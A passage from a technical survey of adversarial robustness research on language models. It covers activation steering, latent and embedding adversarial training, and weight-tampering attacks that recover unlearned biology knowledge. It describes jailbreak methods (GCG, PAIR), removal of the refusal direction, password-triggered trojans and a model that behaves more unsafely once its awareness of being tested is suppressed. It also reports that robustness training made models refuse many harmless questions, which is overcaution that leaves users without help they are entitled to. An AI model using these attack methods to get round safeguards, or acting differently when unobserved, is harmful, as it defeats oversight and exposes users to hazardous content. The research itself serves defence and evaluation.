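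The other behaviour, answering harmful requests, was harder to reproduce. On Gemma, steering at the template positions produced answers that a classifier judged harmful for 50 percent of 22 requests. Optimized suffixes did so for 27 percent, or 32 percent with twice as many search steps. Without a suffix, the rate was at most 14 percent on any of the four models. The suffixes reproduced part of the effect, but it is unknown whether better text exists.

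The measured success rate also depends on the judge. The same Gemma suffixes succeeded for 91 percent of the requests under the looser standard of avoiding refusal phrases.

### What a steered result says about the model

A successful activation search shows what the layers after the intervention can do when given a particular state. If steering makes a model reveal a fact or write a working exploit, those layers must be able to do so with the information they receive. The search does not show whether the earlier layers ever produce such a state from text, because it bypasses them.

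Steering may not even show how the later layers normally work. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a small example in which a network sorts activations of four numbers into classes A and B:

| | Natural activations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) |
| Class B | (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0.5) |

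The steering vector is the difference of means, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. The next layer has three units that take the activation as input, and the network outputs A if any of them is active. One unit computes $\max(0,\,h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)$. Adding the steering vector to $(0,0,1,0)$ gives $(0.5,0.5,1,-0.5)$, which raises this unit's output from 0 to 0.5 while the other two stay at 0, so the network's output changes from B to A. But this unit is 0 for all four natural activations, so the change does not show how the network recognizes A.

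Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention move activations in real language models away from their natural distribution. This does not by itself invalidate the results of those interventions. For instance, a deviation does not undermine a claim about behaviour if it has no effect on the output of later layers. But they show that a deviation with no effect in one context can change the model's answer in another, so testing a few prompts may miss the problem.

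Steering in a straight line is especially risky when natural activations lie along a curve. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a language model's activations encode a normal distribution that the model uses to predict numbers. Linear steering from a mean of 300 towards one of 700 passed through a mean of 500, but the predictions there were much too spread out. Steering along the curve of natural activations kept the spread close to its original value. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) also steers along the curve, using the curve's own coordinates.

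A control position can help distinguish a specific effect from general disruption. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) changed activations in Gemma 3 at two neighbouring positions. The changes were similar in size, but their effects on the model's expressed confidence differed markedly. General disruption from unusual activations would probably have had similar effects at both positions.

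Such checks can make a claim about the model's internal workings more credible, but only an actual input can show that a user can cause the behaviour. Steered activations can still guide the search for such an input, as in Akar's experiments, provided that the researcher judges the resulting text by how the unmodified model responds to it, not by how closely its activations match the steered ones.

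## Whether results in one space predict results in another

An internal state that no input can produce may still help researchers predict how a model responds to inputs. Developers rely on such predictions when they train a model against perturbations in a convenient space and expect it to resist attacks in another. They also do so when they treat a successful attack in a less constrained space as a warning of undiscovered input attacks. Neither prediction follows from the definitions of the spaces, so researchers have to test both.

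### Robust to pixels, fragile inside

Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, studied image classifiers that adversarial training had made robust to pixel perturbations. They split each classifier at a hidden layer into a first part $h$, which turns the image into latents, and a second part $g$, which turns the latents into a label. They then attacked $g$ by perturbing the latents, with a budget based on how far adversarial images move the latents on average. On every dataset, the classifiers made more mistakes under these latent attacks than under pixel attacks.

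A robust network can easily contain a fragile part. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can enlarge a change in its input. For the whole network $f=g\circ h$,

$$L_f\le L_g\,L_h$$

so if both parts have small constants, the whole does too. The converse fails. Suppose $h$ turns one pixel $x$ into the latents $(x,-x)$ and $g$ adds them. The output is always 0, whatever happens to the pixel, but a latent search that raises both latents by 1 raises the output by 2. Kumari and colleagues' budget limits each latent number separately, so it permits many such combinations that no picture produces. Their latent attacks alone therefore don't prove that the classifiers had a hidden weakness to pixels.

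Training against the latent attacks nevertheless improved robustness to pixel attacks. A few extra rounds of training on both pixel and latent perturbations gave 53.8 percent accuracy under pixel attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, compared with 47.1 percent after the same extra training on pixel perturbations alone. On photographed house numbers, the figures were 60.2 and 54.6 percent. Random noise in the latents made little difference. These results are for the best layer on each dataset, so they somewhat overstate the method's benefit.

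### Latent adversarial training

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, apply the same idea to failures that developers do not foresee. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_p\le\varepsilon}\;L\big(g(h(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

For each example, gradient ascent finds the change $\delta_i$ to the latents that does the most damage within the budget. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that this change does less damage.

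The hypothesis is that failures that are hard to elicit from inputs may be easier to elicit from latents, because latents more directly represent the concepts a model uses. For example, a model might misbehave whenever a secret password appears. A search over text has to find the password, and Graham and colleagues' searches always failed when the password had two or three tokens. A search over latents only has to produce the internal state that the password causes. Training could then break the link between that state and the misbehaviour without anyone discovering the password.

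Casper and colleagues tested this with trojans, which are behaviours planted in a model through its training data and set off by a particular trigger. They planted eight in an ImageNet classifier, trained it further on clean data, and measured the trade-off between robustness and accuracy on ordinary pictures. Latent adversarial training improved this trade-off 68 percent more than adversarial training on pixels did, both for 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack and for trojans triggered by a pasted patch. For trojans triggered by a natural feature of the picture, the advantage was only 1.5 percent.

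On a text classifier, the advantage was about 1 percent. The rival method in the text experiments perturbed embeddings, so these experiments compare two continuous spaces and do not test training on token attacks. Casper and colleagues also tried several layers and chose one for its good clean and robust performance, while the rival method has no layer to choose.

In Llama 2 7B, the better method for removing trojans depended on the dataset, even though the trojans were the same. In certain configurations, training with latent perturbations, embedding perturbations or even random noise entrenched a trojan further. On images, adversarial training on pixels often made the classifier more vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

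Protection may not even carry over from one attack on activations to another. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) removed from a model's activations the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. When they calculated this direction from the attacked model itself, a Llama 2 with latent adversarial training refused 16.9 percent of harmful requests, compared with 20.4 percent for the ordinary chat model and 38.1 percent for a version trained on perturbed embeddings.

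The uncertainty ranges of the first two figures overlap, so latent training may not have made the model worse, but it clearly didn't help. Abbas and colleagues found that latent training had concentrated refusal in fewer directions. The two main directions explained about 74 percent of the variation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 54 percent in the ordinary model, so an attacker who removes one direction probably removes more of the refusal mechanism.

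Newer work suggests the method must be applied carefully. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) recommends intervening on a window of tokens at the end of the prompt and avoiding very late layers. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) warns that latent adversarial training needs more than 150,000 examples and can severely reduce a model's usefulness.

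### Training on perturbed embeddings

Adversarial training needs a fresh attack for every training example, which makes token searches very expensive. R2D2, a method that trains on GCG suffixes, uses about 2,570 passes through the model for each attack. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, perturb the embeddings of the request instead, which takes 20 passes. They put the saving over the whole training run at a factor of at least 299. Their main method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), minimizes

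$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid e(x)+\delta^*)-\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid e(x)+\delta^*)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

where $\delta^*$ is the perturbation that makes a harmful answer $\hat y$ to the request $x$ most likely. The first term makes the safe answer $y$ more likely and the harmful one less likely under that perturbation. The second preserves good answers $y'$ to ordinary requests $x'$.

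The training protected five open models, to varying degrees, against attacks that use real text. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded 10 percent of the time against Zephyr 7B after CAT and 40 percent of the time after R2D2. But PAIR still succeeded often against two other models trained with CAT. In a control experiment with a related loss, the same fine-tuning without perturbations gave no protection.

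This transfer is surprising because the perturbations were only 5 to 10 percent as long as a typical embedding. That is probably too little to reach another token, so the model never trained on anything equivalent to a GCG suffix. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a partial explanation. They analyse a simplified transformer that sees $N$ solved examples of a linear regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. An attacker may change the last $M$ examples by up to $\rho$ each. After training with an embedding budget of $\varepsilon$, the model's expected error under attack is at most

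$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix. A larger embedding budget lowers the first term, although the attack happens in the input space.

The same analysis shows that this protection can make predictions less accurate, because the model becomes robust by responding less to everything, including the information it needs. With one input dimension, unit variance, many examples and an embedding factor of $\sigma$, the solution multiplies the correct prediction by $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\varepsilon^2)$. The model therefore predicts half the correct value at $\varepsilon=\sigma$ and a tenth of it at $\varepsilon=3\sigma$.

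Real models show a similar tradeoff. In Fu and Wang's tests on Mistral 7B, CAT lowered GCG's success rate from 74.6 to 7.4 percent, but an AI judge's rate of preferring the model's ordinary answers to a reference model's also fell, from 91 to 16 percent. On Llama 2, the preference rate fell less, from 87 to 68 percent, and GCG's success rate fell from 41.0 to 23.6 percent.

Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. They suggest that evaluations could use embedding attacks, which take less compute, in place of GCG. This is weak evidence, because their p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to only four models, all versions of Gemma trained with the same method.

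### What each kind of training leaves open

*MIXAT* (2025) tests more kinds of attack and finds that training in either space alone leaves large gaps. Its own method paraphrases each harmful request and then perturbs the embeddings of the paraphrase. If $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of paraphrases, the training covers

$$\{\,e(x')+\delta \;:\; x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

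in addition to small perturbations of the original request. The table gives attack success rates for Zephyr 7B on 40 harmful requests. The last column counts a request if any of seven tests succeeded, including four that the table leaves out.

| Training | Paraphrases | PAIR | GCG | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Perturbed embeddings (CAT) | 25.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% |
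| Paraphrases | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% |
| Both, separately | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 22.5% |
| Perturbed paraphrases | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% |

Embedding perturbations protected fairly well against odd suffixes but poorly against rewritten requests, and paraphrases did the reverse. Most of the gain came from using both. Also perturbing the paraphrases lowered the count in the last column from nine requests to six. That drop could be chance, though the same step also helped on Llama 3 8B (from 37.5 to 25.0 percent).

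Some of the protection comes from refusing harmless questions as well as harmful ones. On 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, the original Zephyr complied with 99 percent, the version trained on perturbed paraphrases with 74 percent, and the CAT version with 50 percent. On Llama 3 8B, training on perturbed paraphrases reduced compliance from 98 to 40 percent.

Latent adversarial training gave less consistent results. Against a published Llama 3 8B trained this way, at least one attack succeeded on 40 percent of requests. *MIXAT* repeated the training with the public code but could not reproduce that robustness, and the figure for its retrained model was 67.5 percent.

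### Forecasting attacks on the input

The largest test of prediction in the other direction comes from Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They made 65 versions of Llama 3 8B by applying eight methods for unlearning hazardous biology knowledge and saving the model at several stages. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five input attacks and six tampering attacks, which change the model's embeddings, activations or weights. They measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives about 25 percent. Each attack had to work for all questions at once, so it could not simply supply the answer to each one.

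The success of input attacks correlated with the success of each of four other kinds of attack: embedding attacks, activation attacks, pruning (deleting unimportant weights) and fine-tuning on harmless text. Fine-tuning on biology papers predicted it less well, but the better of two such attacks recovered at least as much as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models.

A stricter test used a private input attack from the UK AI Security Institute that most of the team could not see. The correlations were weaker and held mainly for pruning and harmless fine-tuning, but biology fine-tuning still matched or beat the private attack on 60 models.

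Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering gives an evaluator information that known input attacks do not. Adding tampering results to a linear model with four predictors raised the correlation between its predictions and the results of the worst input attack from 0.77 to 0.83, but did not improve its predictions for the average input attack.

These results come from a single base model, and the 65 versions are not independent. Some of the correlation may reflect how far the unlearning had progressed at each saved stage. In a smaller experiment on refusal, with nine models, tampering success did not clearly correlate with the success of single-message input attacks. It did correlate with the success of Cascade, a private attack that spreads over several messages, but did not usually exceed it. Tampering results on one biology test also poorly predicted results on a different one.

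### A cautious estimate or an empty one

Che and colleagues compare tampering tests to designing buildings for loads several times greater than they will ever carry. Input tests reveal only failures that current attacks find, and attackers keep improving. An evaluator who wants a safety margin can use tampering to test a model under conditions more extreme than any user could create. Tampering tests also take little compute. An embedding or activation attack took 600 forward and 600 backward passes, while GCG took between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes.

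A less constrained search can also create conditions that are hard to produce with text. Mishra and colleagues cite an Anthropic evaluation in which Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests. When the evaluators steered its activations to suppress its awareness of being tested, unsafe behaviour increased, reaching 8 percent in one trial.

A margin is informative only if it separates safer models from less safe ones. Che and colleagues' results for six unlearning methods raise doubts about whether it does. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions, on which the original model scored 70 percent. It leaves out two methods that ruined the model's fluency.

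| Method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |

The tampering results are 23 to 38 points higher than the input results, and they rank the methods differently. RR resisted input attacks best but came fifth under tampering, while RMU came fourth against input attacks and first under tampering. The last column describes a real risk for a model with public weights, but using it to choose a method for a hosted model would mean rejecting RR, which best resisted every input attack tried. Adding latent adversarial training to RMU improved none of the three results (last row).

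The freer search can succeed on every model, in which case the estimate can't distinguish good unlearning from bad. With more optimization steps, Chen and colleagues needed only one or two soft-prompt vectors to extract every answer, even from models that had never learned the answers.

A low result is much more useful for prediction. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests models whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data. These models resisted activation attacks about as well as models with leading safeguards added after training, and withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related text. An evaluator who sees such a result has good reason to expect that an ordinary prompt will elicit little hazardous knowledge.

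### When one space really bounds another

A true bound needs more than a correlation. Let $X$ be the set of permitted inputs, $e(x)$ the internal state that input $x$ produces, and $V$ the set of states the freer search may use. If $V$ contains $e(x)$ for every permitted $x$, then

$$\max_{x\in X}J(e(x))\;\le\;\sup_{v\in V}J(v)\;\le\;\hat J+\eta$$

where $\hat J$ is the best value the search found and $\eta$ is the most by which it may have fallen short of the true optimum. If $J$ is the probability of an unwanted behaviour, $\hat J$ is 3 percent and $\eta$ is 1 percent, no permitted input can make that behaviour more than 4 percent likely. The two inequalities require that every input has a counterpart in the freer space, that the budget includes it, and that the search comes close to the optimum.

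Many searches that look freer lack some of the counterparts. A soft prompt does not cover conversations or texts longer than itself. A single steering vector at a given layer reaches only points along one line from each natural state, and a search over image latents excludes images that the decoder cannot produce. Fine-tuning changes the model, and therefore the function $J$, rather than searching over inputs, so its record of 64 out of 65 is an observed regularity that no inequality guarantees.

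Matching the budgets is difficult because an encoder distorts a pixel ball into an ellipsoid. If the encoder stretches changes tenfold in one direction and leaves them unchanged in another, a latent ball that covers the resulting ellipse has ten times its area. With 50 directions of each kind, the ball's volume is 10<sup>50</sup> times that of the region the pixel changes can reach. A smaller ball would leave out some points that correspond to real inputs.

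Kumari and colleagues base their budget on an average shift, so it may exclude latents from unusually effective adversarial pictures. Most of the states within the budget may also be unreachable. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a latent perturbation is hard to interpret or choose in a principled way.

The last condition, a near-optimal search, is the hardest to check because $\eta$ is almost never known for a large neural network. In Che and colleagues' tests on the original Llama model, before any unlearning, the best input attack reached 75 percent and the best tampering attack only 71, so the tampering search may have fallen short. A substitute component can cause the opposite error and overstate success, as it did for Chameleon, where the measured success rate came from states that the real tokenizer never produced.

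*TamperBench* (2026) tries to get closer to the worst case by running many kinds of tampering and tuning the settings of each. Even so, a broad set of separate attacks can miss an effective combination. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood extensive fine-tuning, but no model in that study, filtered or not, withstood fine-tuning combined with relevant documents in the prompt.
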